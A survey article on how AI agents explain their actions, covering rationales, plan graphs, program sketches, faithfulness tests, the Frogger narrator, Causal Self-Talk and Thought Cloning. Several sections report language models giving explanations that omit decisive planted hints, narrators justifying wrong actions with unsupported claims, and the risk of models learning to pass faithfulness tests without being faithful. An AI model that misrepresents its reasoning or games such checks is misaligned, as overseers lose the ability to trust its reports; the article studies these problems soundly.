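# How AI agents explain themselves: written rationales, plan graphs and program sketches

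## What it means for an agent to explain itself

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and seeing the result. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a language model that books a flight by clicking through an airline's website. Some agents also explain each choice as they make it, with a reason in ordinary language, a graph of planned steps, or a program short enough for a person to read. People who supervise agents want these explanations to learn why an agent did what it did. Engineers often want them for another reason, since many language models do better at a task when they write out their working first. An explanation can improve an agent's performance without showing why it acted, and the reverse is also possible.

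An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A policy can be a few lines of code or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. If a large language model chooses the actions, the system is called an *LLM agent*.

### From one prediction to a trajectory

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey of the field, write the loop in two lines:

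```
aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)
sₜ₊₁ = Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)
```

Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, including its memory. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, and the agent draws its action aₜ from those probabilities. It then receives an observation oₜ and updates its state. The full record of a run (states, actions, observations and any text the agent wrote) is a *trajectory*.

Most methods for explaining AI were developed for systems that make one prediction at a time, such as labelling a photograph. A typical method scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) explain that when such a method is applied to an agent, the scores may show which features of the scene led to an action, but not how the action helps toward the long-term goal or how the agent expects to deal with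 the consequences. Agents can also change their plans halfway, and those changes need explaining too. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) add that success and failure depend on the whole trajectory. A user may want to know why an agent abandoned a strategy, or how an error made several steps earlier persisted until the end.

Explaining an action can require combining several observations, as in this simplified version of a task that Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built for experiments on LLM agents in *Computation, Not Memory*. A folder holds two unlocked files, alpha.log and gamma.log, and one locked file, beta.log. The agent must move every unlocked file to an archive and never touch a locked one. While the agent is working, a background program reports that it has switched the lock on gamma.log, without giving the new setting. Moving gamma.log would now break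 the rule, but no single observation shows this. An explanation of why the agent should leave the file alone has to combine the initial listing, which shows it unlocked, with the report that its lock was switched.

### Intrinsic and post-hoc explanation

An agent produces an *intrinsic* explanation as part of deciding, while a *post-hoc* explanation comes afterwards, from the agent or from some other method. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on how the model is designed. An intrinsically interpretable model is built to be transparent, whereas post-hoc methods try to explain a finished black-box model without changing its internals.

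The line between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations is not always clear. Raza and colleagues count a language model's reasoning traces as intrinsic, but Chaduvula and colleagues class prompting for such traces as a post-hoc technique, presumably because a prompt leaves the model unchanged. For agents, timing is the more useful criterion, because only text written before an action can influence it.

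Intrinsic explanation is also only one route to transparency. Raza and colleagues sort the available mechanisms into five families:

- intrinsic mechanisms, such as structured reasoning traces and explicit plans
- post-hoc mechanisms, such as scores for the parts of the input
- mechanistic ones, which probe or alter a model's internal representations
- operational ones, such as signed logs and replay of past runs
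- social ones, in which people question an agent and contest its decisions

They recommend checking the intrinsic account against mechanistic and operational evidence where a misleading explanation would do serious harm. Their example record of an agent's decision therefore pairs a plan graph, including the options the agent rejected, with logs of every tool the agent used.

### A rationale, a plan graph and a program

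The simplest form of intrinsic explanation is a *self-rationale*, meaning reasons in ordinary language that an agent gives for its own action. For the file chore it might run:

> beta.log was locked at the start. gamma.log was unlocked, but the background program has since switched its lock, so it is now locked. Only alpha.log is safe to move.

When a language model writes text like this step by step before its answer or action, the text is a *chain of thought*.

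A *plan graph* sets out steps or subgoals and links each one to the steps it depends on:

```
check alpha.log ──> move alpha.log if unlocked ──┐
check beta.log  ──> move beta.log if unlocked  ──┼──> finish
check gamma.log ──> move gamma.log if unlocked ──┘
```

Unlike the rationale, the graph shows that the three checks can happen in any order but must all be done before the agent finishes. Ordered lists and trees are simple plan graphs.

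A *program sketch* is a partial program. Its author fixes the structure and leaves holes, and a search procedure, a learning algorithm or a language model fills them:

```
for file in [alpha.log, beta.log, gamma.log]:
    if ??(file, history):
        move(file, archive)
finish()
```

The hole, marked `??`, needs a test for whether a file is unlocked. The test "It was unlocked at the start" fits the hole but fails as soon as the background program switches a lock. A correct test counts how many times the file's lock has changed. The file is unlocked now if it started unlocked and the count is even, or if it started locked and the count is odd.

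The rationale explains one decision, the plan graph covers one run of the task, and the finished program covers every run, including those from starting arrangements nobody has tried. Readers therefore learn more from the program about what the agent will do tomorrow, but will probably prefer the rationale if they want to know why it left gamma.log alone this morning.

### How an explanation connects to the action

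The form of an explanation does not show whether it is connected to the agent's action. A plan graph might be a picture on a supervisor's screen, part of the text given to a language model before it chooses an action, or the instructions the system runs.

In the weakest case, the explanation only accompanies the action. One component selects the action and another writes a reason for it, perhaps after training on reasons that people wrote for similar choices. Deleting the reason would not change the agent's behaviour.

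In the middle case the agent *reads the explanation before acting*. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) gives the contrast with acting directly in symbols. Let xₜ be everything in front of the agent at turn t, and rₜ the reasoning it writes there:

```
reason, then act:   rₜ ~ π(· | xₜ),   aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ, rₜ)
act directly:       aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ)
```

The reasoning rₜ is now an input to the choice of action, so it can affect that choice. But xₜ is also an input, and the formula allows a policy to select its action from xₜ alone. The reasoning would then come before the action without influencing it.

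An explanation is most tightly connected to what an agent does when the explanation is itself executed. A component called an executor carries out the program or plan step by step. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that program-like traces, unlike ordinary prose, can be run directly. In the completed file program, the line that a person reads also determines whether gamma.log moves.

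Even when an agent executes its explanation, the explanation can be incomplete or inaccurate. If a neural network fills the hole in a program sketch, readers can understand the rest of the program but not that part. If another language model executes a plan, it may skip steps or improvise, so researchers have to measure *plan adherence*, the degree to which the executed actions complete the steps of the stated plan. A program also shows what the agent does with a given input, but not why the search chose that program over others.

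### Faithful or merely convincing

The rationale about gamma.log reads well, but that is weak evidence that it describes what happened inside the agent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. Later work relies on this distinction. They treat a separate text generator trained on human explanations as a standard example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. A persuasive but false explanation may be worse than none. Their high-stakes example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation of how the program reached it.

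Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only judge whether it sounds right. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the explanations with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers.

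They also think a builder's claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs checking like any other. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and on which kinds of input, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it doesn't match the model.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose the agent writes "beta.log is unlocked, so I will move it", and moves it for that reason. The explanation is faithful even though the reasoning is wrong. Nwadike and colleagues call the soundness of the steps *validity*. A supervisor looking for the cause of a mistake needs explanations that are faithful even when the steps are not valid.

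### Testing by intervention

Researchers have no independent record of a neural network's true reasons to compare with its explanation, so they use *intervention tests*, in which they change something and observe the effect. If an agent depends on a step in its reasoning, changing that step should change its action in a predictable way. Most of these tests were first used on language models answering questions, and they also work for agents if researchers measure the action instead of the answer.

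**Truncation** cuts the reasoning short. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut it after each sentence in turn, ask for an answer at each cut, and count how often that answer matches the one given with the full text. If the answer stops changing early on, it was already settled before the later sentences. In a variant, the experimenters insert a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. According to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a changed answer indicates that the model is not ignoring the text.

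The inference is flawed, though, because cutting the text disturbs the format as well as removing content. A model that normally acts after a complete block of reasoning may behave oddly after half a block, whatever the missing half contained. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares truncated reasoning with neutral filler to separate the effect of the content from that of the format.

Researchers also use **filler text** as a test in its own right, in two different ways. Lanham and colleagues replace the reasoning with rows of dots and measure accuracy. Extra text gives a language model extra computation before it answers, so if dots helped as much as sentences, the model could be doing the useful computation without writing it down. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replace the reasoning with a single ellipsis and check only whether the answer changes,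 regardless of whether it is correct. Lanham and colleagues also paraphrase the reasoning to test whether the benefit comes from information hidden in the exact wording. Paraphrasing should destroy such a code but preserve the ordinary meaning.

**Swapped reasoning** tests whether an agent follows the explanation or the facts when the two conflict. Mouseli and Moayedi make two copies of a history that differ only in whether one file started out locked, have the agent reason about each copy, and swap the reasoning. The agent then sees a history in which the file is locked, along with reasoning that treats it as unlocked. If it moves the file, its action followed the reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a looser design, in which the agent is given the first 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the reasoning from another decision that ended in a different action. Control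 pairs, in which the situation and the borrowed reasoning point to the same action, show how the agent behaves without a conflict.

If replacing the agent's text with a different one changes its action, that is good evidence that the text can affect what the agent does. It is weaker evidence about ordinary runs, because the agent would seldom write the replacement text given the same history. A text that affects the action may also leave out other things that affected it.

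Experimenters can also study that last problem with **planted hints**, changing the input and then inspecting the explanation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added a user's guess to a question, or rearranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Because experimenters know the hint is there, they can measure whether it changes the answer and then check whether the explanation mentions it. Anthropic, an AI company that later ran tests of this kind, compared the method to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits it.

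An explanation that omits a decisive hint is at least incomplete, but researchers dispute whether it is also unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short narrative must compress a computation spread across a whole network, so an omission may reflect selection rather than falsehood. They propose sampling many explanations of the same answer. If some mention the hint, selection is the more likely reason that others omit it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways an unmentioned hint could act: it might produce glaringly bad logic, a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, or a change only in how the problem is framed at the start. In each case the hint works through the written reasoning, and a careful reader might notice the distortion without learning its source. Tests that use planted hints can only check for causes that researchers thought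 to plant.

Plans allow an intervention over a longer stretch of the run. Raza and colleagues describe changing the plan at some step, replaying the rest of the run, and comparing the two outcomes. If the outcomes differ, the plan mattered. Matching outcomes are harder to interpret because an agent can reach the same outcome in several ways, so it helps to compare the actions along the way as well. When the explanation is a program that the system executes, the test is almost unnecessary, since editing a line changes the behaviour.

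None of this proves that an explanation is faithful. Lanham and colleagues present each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of failure, so an explanation that passes them all may still fail in a way that no one has thought of yet.

### Three questions about accuracy

People often use the phrase "trade-off between explanation and accuracy" to cover at least three separate questions, each of which needs its own experiment. *Task accuracy* is how well the agent does its job, measured as a success rate, a score or a share of correct decisions.

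Running the same agent on the same task with and without an explanation shows whether producing the explanation changes accuracy. But writing an explanation also gives the agent more computation, a limit that Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge in their own comparison. A better score might come from the content of the reasoning or just from the additional processing, and the filler test helps distinguish the two. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful, because an agent's reasoning can fully determine its action even when that action is wrong.

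*Does restricting the agent to a readable form change task accuracy?* Answering this requires comparing different agents, one using the best policy anyone can find among, say, short programs and the other using the best policy anyone can find without that restriction. Baier and colleagues mention a branch of machine learning that deliberately accepts the restriction to learn policies that people can read from the start. A short program cannot express everything that a large network can, so the restriction may reduce accuracy. It may also improve accuracy by excluding policies that fit the training situations through some quirk and fail elsewhere. If a program is poorly suited to the task, the restriction can make an agent less accurate even when explaining itself would not.

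*Does training for accuracy make the explanation less faithful?* Answering this requires measuring faithfulness in the same agent before and after training. Turpin and colleagues note that training objectives do not explicitly reward a model for reporting its reasons correctly. They add that the human explanations from which models learn are often incomplete and sometimes false, and that training on people's approval may favour text that looks good to them. Training can also encourage faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues point to methods that penalise a model when its answers stay the same although someone has altered its reasoning. But rewarding a model for passing a particular test is a risky substitute for rewarding faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who rely on planted hints may end up training models to mention hints without making the rest of the explanation more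 faithful.

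## A Frogger-playing agent that narrates its moves

In the arcade game *Frogger*, the player guides a frog across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their collaborators, mostly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used the game to build an early agent that explains every move in ordinary language. A separate neural network, the narrator, writes the explanation after each move, imitating what human players said about their own moves.

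The idea in *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) came from the observation that people often lack full access to the reasons for their own behaviour and make up a plausible explanation when pressed. Listeners accept such explanations and still learn something from them. The researchers wanted a machine to do the same, and they stated openly that its explanations need not reflect its real decision process. In exchange, they hoped the explanations would be quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow. A literal explanation of a game-playing agent's move might be only that "the action had the highest Q value given this state", where a Q value is the agent's estimate of the reward that will follow from an action.

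### Collecting the players' reasons

For the 2017 version, 12 people recorded themselves playing and thinking aloud, which gave 225 actions paired with reasons. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that could generate a similar sentence for any situation in the game. The grammar supplied the network's training sentences and the correct answers used for scoring. On three maps with different amounts of traffic, the network's sentence matched the correct rule 69 to 80 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common kind of reason scored at most 20 per cent. These scores show that the sentences suited the situation, but they don't measure whether the sentences gave the agent's own reasons.

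Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the artificial sentences with real speech. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the microphone so they could explain it. Software transcribed each explanation, and the player could correct the text before continuing. After the game, players stepped through a replay and checked each explanation against its move. The researchers collected more than 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations.

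### From a game board to a sentence

The narrator is an encoder-decoder network, a design from machine translation. The encoder reads a sequence of symbols and turns it into numbers, which the decoder uses to write a sentence one word at a time. Here the symbols represent each object on the board, the frog's position, its latest action and the number of lives left.

The researchers trained two versions of the narrator. The *focused-view* narrator receives only a 7×7 window of squares around the frog, a size they chose because a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, could play well with it. The *complete-view* narrator receives the whole board. While training it, they gave each square a 20 per cent chance of being blanked out, so that the network would not learn coincidental patterns.

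For one move to the left, the focused-view narrator wrote, "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The complete-view narrator's reason for the same move was three times as long. It mentioned logs that would not arrive in time and a plan for the jump after this one. It also contained the word "law", evidently a mistake for "log".

### What the user studies measured

In the first 2019 study, 128 people watched five short videos, each showing one move with three written reasons. One reason came from the narrator (focused-view for half the participants, complete-view for the other half), another was picked at random from the players' reasons, and the third was a human reason that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, whether each reason gave them confidence in the character's ability, looked human-made, justified the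 action, and helped them understand the behaviour. Both narrators' reasons scored higher than the random ones on all four measures, and the best human reasons scored higher than both narrators'. The random reasons were easy to beat, as the researchers acknowledge, because a random reason usually describes some other situation.

The second study asked 65 new participants to compare the two narrators directly. The table shows how many preferred each.

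| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Participants preferred the complete view by roughly three to one, and they liked its extra detail and the impression of planning ahead. Looking back on the project, *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) describes the focused view as the one that matches what the agent takes into account. The researchers had expected the complete view to draw on information that the algorithm ignores, so the explanations people preferred could mention things outside the agent's field of view.

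Human players made the moves in the videos, and the researchers fed those moves to the narrators afterwards. Participants who reported confidence in "the agent" were therefore watching human play, not an AI policy. The studies are good evidence that the narrators' sentences were plausible, but they could not have tested whether they were faithful to an AI agent's decisions.

### Why the narration leaves the score alone

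With π for the policy and N for the narrator, the system works like this:

```
the agent moves:          aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)
the narrator explains:    rₜ ~ N(· | sₜ, aₜ)
```

The first line does not include the reason rₜ, so switching off the narrator would not change any move or the final score. This is not true of agents trained to act on their own explanations. Developers can therefore add a narrator to any policy without losing task accuracy. The score could change only if a person read the reasons and intervened, and participants could not do this in either study.

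The same two lines show why the reasons can be false. Imagine one agent that moves left because it has learned that logs lead to reward, and another that moves left at random. The narrator receives the same board and action for both, so it cannot give them different explanations. "So I can jump onto the next log" might be true of the first agent but would be false of the second. A reason is true only when the agent's policy happens to work the way human players say they do.

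### Language models as narrators

Large language models removed the need to collect thousands of spoken reasons. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) also gave the narrator some information about the policy. They recorded many runs of a simulated search-and-rescue team and trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate the agents' choices. For each action, they gave GPT-4 the tests along the relevant branch and asked for an explanation. In a study with 32 people, participants preferred these explanations to fill-in-the-blank templates and did not prefer human-written explanations to them. GPT-4 also made fewer false statements with the tree than without it. Two policies that make the same move can now receive different explanations, which was not possible with the Frogger narrator. The tree is still an approximation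 of the policy, so the researchers call its tests rules the agent *may* have used.

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, audited language models that narrated an agent's actions without such help. The agent tracks hourly electricity demand in Germany and nudges generation up or down. It uses active inference, which means it keeps an explicit probabilistic estimate of the world and picks actions it expects will keep that estimate accurate and bring about the outcomes it prefers. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the agent's old and new estimates, the latest reading, the forecast and the chosen action, and explained the action in one sentence.

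The auditors first added 600 megawatts to ten readings in a row, which pushed the agent's estimate off by as much as 490 megawatts. None of the 30 resulting explanations flagged a problem. They were faithful in the sense that they accurately described the agent's mistaken estimate, but they would not have warned an operator that the data were bad. The result may be weak evidence about language models in general, because the shift was under 1 per cent of the grid's capacity and the auditors did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it.

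Next they collected cases in which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction even though its own planner had a better option in the other. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. In one case, the agent cut generation while demand was rising, and Claude 3 Opus explained that the agent was "anticipating a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". But the forecast in its prompt was higher than the latest reading, and the standard prompt contained no figure for current generation.

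Raval and colleagues warn that their prompt inflates these rates. They asked the model *why* the agent chose the action, which assumes a good reason, and told it to focus on practical implications, "not the math". For the wrong actions, they also described the choice as deliberate. They therefore treat the rates as upper bounds, and they have not run a neutral prompt that asks whether the action fits the data. They also didn't log how they picked the 20 cases, which all came from about eight days of data. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

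A better prompt would probably produce more warnings, but the narration would still lack the agent's reasons, because the agent chooses by scoring its options and the narrator isn't given the scores. Like the Frogger network, the narrator can only produce a guess based on the situation and the action.

### Tying the narration to a record

A narrator can avoid some of this guessing if it is allowed to state only what a log supports. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for LLM agents that use tools. It splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step of the log, a language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled and what evidence it has for each, with a pointer to the supporting entry. Ordinary code then removes any claim without a valid pointer and labels mismatches, such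 as a requirement that the agent treats as settled with no evidence. A language model then writes the explanation and may use only the checked report.

The researchers ran the system on 548 logs of agents answering questions with tools such as web search. For 32 of the logs, a human annotator wrote a reference report. The system's reports reproduced 82 per cent of the reference on average, against 6 per cent when the same language model filled in the same form in a single attempt. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which marked an entry wrong for any slip on the researchers' own complicated form. Comparing the finished explanations is fairer. Human raters judged the overall quality positively for 97 per cent of the system's explanations. For explanations that the model wrote straight from the log, the paper gives 22 per cent in one place and 31 per cent in another. Raters rejected about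 half of those direct explanations as unfaithful to the log, and none of the system's.

"Faithful" here means that the report matches the log. In the file-moving chore described earlier, such a report could show that the agent moved gamma.log after receiving notice that its lock had switched, but not whether the model overlooked or misunderstood the notice, because the log doesn't record that. This system also works after the run is over, so, like the Frogger narrator, it doesn't affect task accuracy.

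### Useful to whom, and for which decision?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models' explanations of their own outputs can help people act even though their faithfulness is doubtful. The researchers suggest three uses: putting technical explanations into plain words, giving a decision-maker arguments to weigh, and adding other points of view to a group's discussion. They concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they report no experiment.

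The argument and the concession are consistent if they apply to different decisions. A doctor can check a model's reasons for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, and it doesn't matter whether the model used those reasons to reach the diagnosis. An operator who wants to know why an agent cut generation has nothing comparable to check the agent's explanation against.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied the decision to *accept or reject an answer*. They showed people AI answers to hard science and mathematics exam questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and each condition had 25 people. The table leaves out a fifth condition, in which people saw a summary of the model's reasoning.

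| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A case for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People most often rated the one-sided case as helpful (83 per cent of responses), but they also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing. Their data support a milder conclusion, because acceptance rose by 14 points for correct answers and only 4 points for wrong ones. Arguments on both sides did the most to keep people from accepting wrong answers. People who said they already knew the answer judged best with no explanation, while people who could not solve the problem did worst without one.

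The evidence is more encouraging for predicting what a system will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question. The gain depended on how the question was altered and who was predicting. A weaker language model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, since the stronger model already predicted fairly well without the explanations. In both papers, the model that gave the answer also wrote the explanation. There is less reason to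 expect a separate narrator's explanations to help with prediction, and the Frogger studies did not ask anyone to predict a move.

Narration is least suited to repairing an agent, because the reasoning comes from the narrator rather than the policy that chooses the moves. One participant in the second Frogger study preferred the complete view because, after a failure, "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". An engineer who tried this could spend a week correcting how the agent assesses distant logs when the policy had never used them.

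## Agents trained to act on their own explanations

The Frogger narrator wrote each reason after the move, so its sentences could not affect how the agent played. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) describes an agent trained to use its own explanation as an input. At every step the agent writes a short message about where things are and receives it as input at the next step. During training, the researchers sometimes erased the agent's memory and left it with only the message. To cope with this, the agent has to use what the message contains, and a person can redirect it by editing the message.

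### Five requirements that conflict

Roy and his co-authors, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, began with five properties that they wanted from any system for explaining an AI:

- *grounded*: it uses terms that people understand, such as rooms and objects
- *flexible*: it can produce explanations in many forms, including categories, sentences and graphs
- *minimally interfering*: it has little effect on how the AI trains or performs
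- *scalable*: it works on a network of any size without much extra labour
- *faithful*: it describes the AI accurately, ideally in a way that intervention tests can check

Most methods sacrifice some of these to achieve others. Engineers can force a network to pass its computation through categories people chose in advance. The explanation is grounded and faithful, but the restriction interferes with the network and may reduce its performance. Researchers can instead analyze a trained network neuron by neuron. This doesn't affect performance and may reveal real causes, but it takes many hours and often covers only a handful of neurons in one network. Methods that score parts of the input interfere very little, but scores are the only explanations they can give.

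A *decoder* comes closest to meeting all the requirements. It is a small extra network that learns to read information out of the agent's memory and express it in understandable terms. It fails only on faithfulness, because it can show that the memory contains a fact but not that the agent uses the fact when it acts. Roy and colleagues started with a decoder and looked for a way to make it faithful.

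### How erasing the memory makes the message matter

The agent has a memory mₜ, which it updates with each new observation oₜ and uses to choose its actions. A decoder g reads the memory and writes the message zₜ. These lines show what goes into the next memory in each design:

```
ordinary decoder:     zₜ ~ g(mₜ)     mₜ₊₁ = f(oₜ₊₁, mₜ)
re-routed decoder:    zₜ ~ g(mₜ)     mₜ₊₁ = f(oₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)
Causal Self-Talk,
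after an erasure:     zₜ ~ g(mₜ)     mₜ₊₁ = f(oₜ₊₁, zₜ, m₀)
```

An ordinary decoder's message has no effect on what the agent does. If the message is fed back into the agent, it can influence the action, but the agent doesn't need it, because everything in the message came from the memory, which the agent still has.

Causal Self-Talk removes this duplication by replacing the agent's current memory during training with an earlier one from the same episode, while keeping the latest message. In the experiments, the earlier memory was always m₀, the blank memory from the start of the episode, so the message was the agent's only source for what it had known a moment before.

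Training combines several processes. The agent learns its task from rewards, as usual. The decoder learns to write accurate messages, because the researchers supply the correct content as a training target. The third process teaches the agent to use the message after an erasure, and the researchers tried three versions of it:

- *Reinforcement learning* erases the memory during live play, with a 3 per cent chance at each step. The agent plays on, and the rewards it earns teach it to use the message.
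- *Memory reconstruction* works on recordings of past play. It calculates the memory that the agent would have formed after an erasure and penalises any difference from the memory it really had.
- *Policy distillation* also uses recordings, but compares behaviour. It penalises differences between the action probabilities after an erasure and the ones the agent really had, over a stretch of later steps.

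The versions that use recordings need no extra play, because they never make the agent play with an erased memory. Policy distillation also targets explanation more directly. It favours messages that reproduce whatever the agent was going to do, even if that was a mistake, while reinforcement learning favours messages that lead to good results. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that these goals coincided in their task but might not in others.

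### Finding the right duck

The researchers tested the method in DaxDucks, a game set in a simulated 3D building. The agent starts in a central room, and each of the four outer rooms contains an identical-looking duck. Each duck has one of four tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". An instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" tells the agent which duck to touch, but the agent can read a duck's tag only by entering its room and looking at it. Touching any duck ends the trial, and touching the right one earns a reward. The agent then returns to the central room and gets a new instruction. Before each new trial, there is a 10 per cent chance that the game shuffles the tags. To do well, the agent has to remember where each tag was and notice when its information is out of date.

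The agent's messages either gave a room for each of the four tags or stated in a sentence which room held the duck mentioned in the current instruction.

Roy and colleagues first measured how well the messages agreed with behaviour in ordinary play. Whenever the agent was in the central room, they checked how much probability its message gave to the room it visited next. Causal Self-Talk agents and agents with the simpler decoders scored similarly.

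They then edited the message at the start of each trial to place the wanted duck in a random outer room, and measured how often the agent went there next. An agent that ignored the message would do so about a quarter of the time. The ordinary decoder cannot exceed that rate because its message doesn't affect the agent's actions, and re-routing the message raised the rate only slightly. With the four-tag message, all three versions of Causal Self-Talk made the agent much more likely to go to the room named in the edited message. Agents whose messages had matched their behaviour about equally well in ordinary play therefore responded very differently to the edits, so agreement alone was a poor guide to whether the message influenced behaviour.

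Sentences worked less well, perhaps because each one described a single tag. Reinforcement learning still had a strong effect, and policy distillation had a moderate one. Memory reconstruction either failed to make the sentence control behaviour or disrupted the agent's learning of the task.

Edited messages could also help the agents. The researchers shuffled the tags before every trial, which made the agents' memories of them useless, and inserted messages with the true locations. The trained agents used them to find the right ducks, and the reinforcement learning version did so most effectively.

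Causal Self-Talk had little effect on task accuracy. Roy and colleagues report that all their agents, including those with ordinary and re-routed decoders, earned similarly high rewards, up to about 200 per episode. The exception was memory reconstruction with sentences, which sometimes interfered with learning. But the researchers had designed DaxDucks to be easy to learn, so these results are weak evidence that the method would not reduce accuracy on a harder task.

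The faithfulness result also has an important limit. Because training always erased the agent's memory back to the start of the episode, an edited message works reliably only if someone erases the memory too. In ordinary play, the intact memory contains the same information as the message, so the agent could be acting on memory alone. Erasing everything also means that the message must carry all the information the task requires. Four locations fit easily, but a long, complicated task would need far more. Roy and colleagues suggest going back to more recent memories rather than to the start of the episode, so that the agent has to combine the message with what it already knew. They add that a complete answer to "Why did you do that?" might also need the agent's goals and plans, which these messages left out.

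### Imitating thoughts as well as actions

Instead of erasing an agent's memory, Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained it on examples of useful thoughts. The starting point was behavioural cloning, in which an agent learns to copy the actions in a set of demonstrations. In Thought Cloning, each demonstrated action comes with a thought, such as "open red door to explore". One network learns to write the thought, and another learns to choose an action from the thought, the mission and the observations so far. Training minimises the sum, over all steps, of:

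```
−2 log π(thoughtₜ | mission, observations, earlier thoughts)
 − log π(actionₜ  | mission, observations, thoughtₜ)
```

Each term is small when the network gives a high probability to the demonstrated thought or action.

Hu and Clune used BabyAI, a grid world of nine rooms with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. Missions are written in English and can combine several tasks, such as opening a door and then putting one object next to another. After training on a million demonstrations, the Thought Cloning agent succeeded more often than the behavioural cloning agent, and it learned faster. It also beat a nearly identical network that received no example thoughts, so its larger size does not explain the gain. Its advantage grew as the missions became longer and more complex than those in training.

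The agent's thoughts clearly influenced its actions. When Hu and Clune replaced only the agent's thoughts with correct ones, it performed almost perfectly, even on the hardest missions. Apart from movement, the agent almost always stated an action in its thoughts before taking it, such as picking up an object or opening a door. Stopping the agent whenever it wrote about doing something forbidden, such as touching a red object, therefore prevented nearly all violations.

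Reading the agent's thoughts also helped the researchers repair it, which the Frogger narration could not have done. An early version did well in training but kept switching between wrong plans in testing. Its thoughts revealed that it had never practised recovering from a wrong thought, because it had always received correct ones during training. The researchers fixed this by gradually replacing the supplied thoughts with the agent's own.

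These results depend on the quality of the example thoughts. The demonstrations came from a hand-written program that solves BabyAI missions, although the paper's subtitle refers to human thinking. Fixed rules translated the program's internal state into sentences, so each thought was a true reason for the action paired with it, apart from some noise that the researchers added deliberately. Hu and Clune hope to use online videos of people talking while they play or work, but people's commentary may not give the true reasons for their actions. They recognise that an agent could learn to imitate false but persuasive rationalisations.

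### Explanations that help only during training

Learning to produce explanations can improve an agent even if it never acts on them. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects. The answer might be the only green object in one trial and the only large one in another, so the agent has to compare all four objects to know which feature matters.

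During training, the environment supplied explanations for the agent to predict. Some described the object in front of the agent, and others stated why its choice had been right or wrong. Agents that learned to predict these explanations solved more than 90 per cent of the tasks in both 2D and 3D worlds. Without explanations, agents learned part of the 2D task and stayed near chance in 3D.

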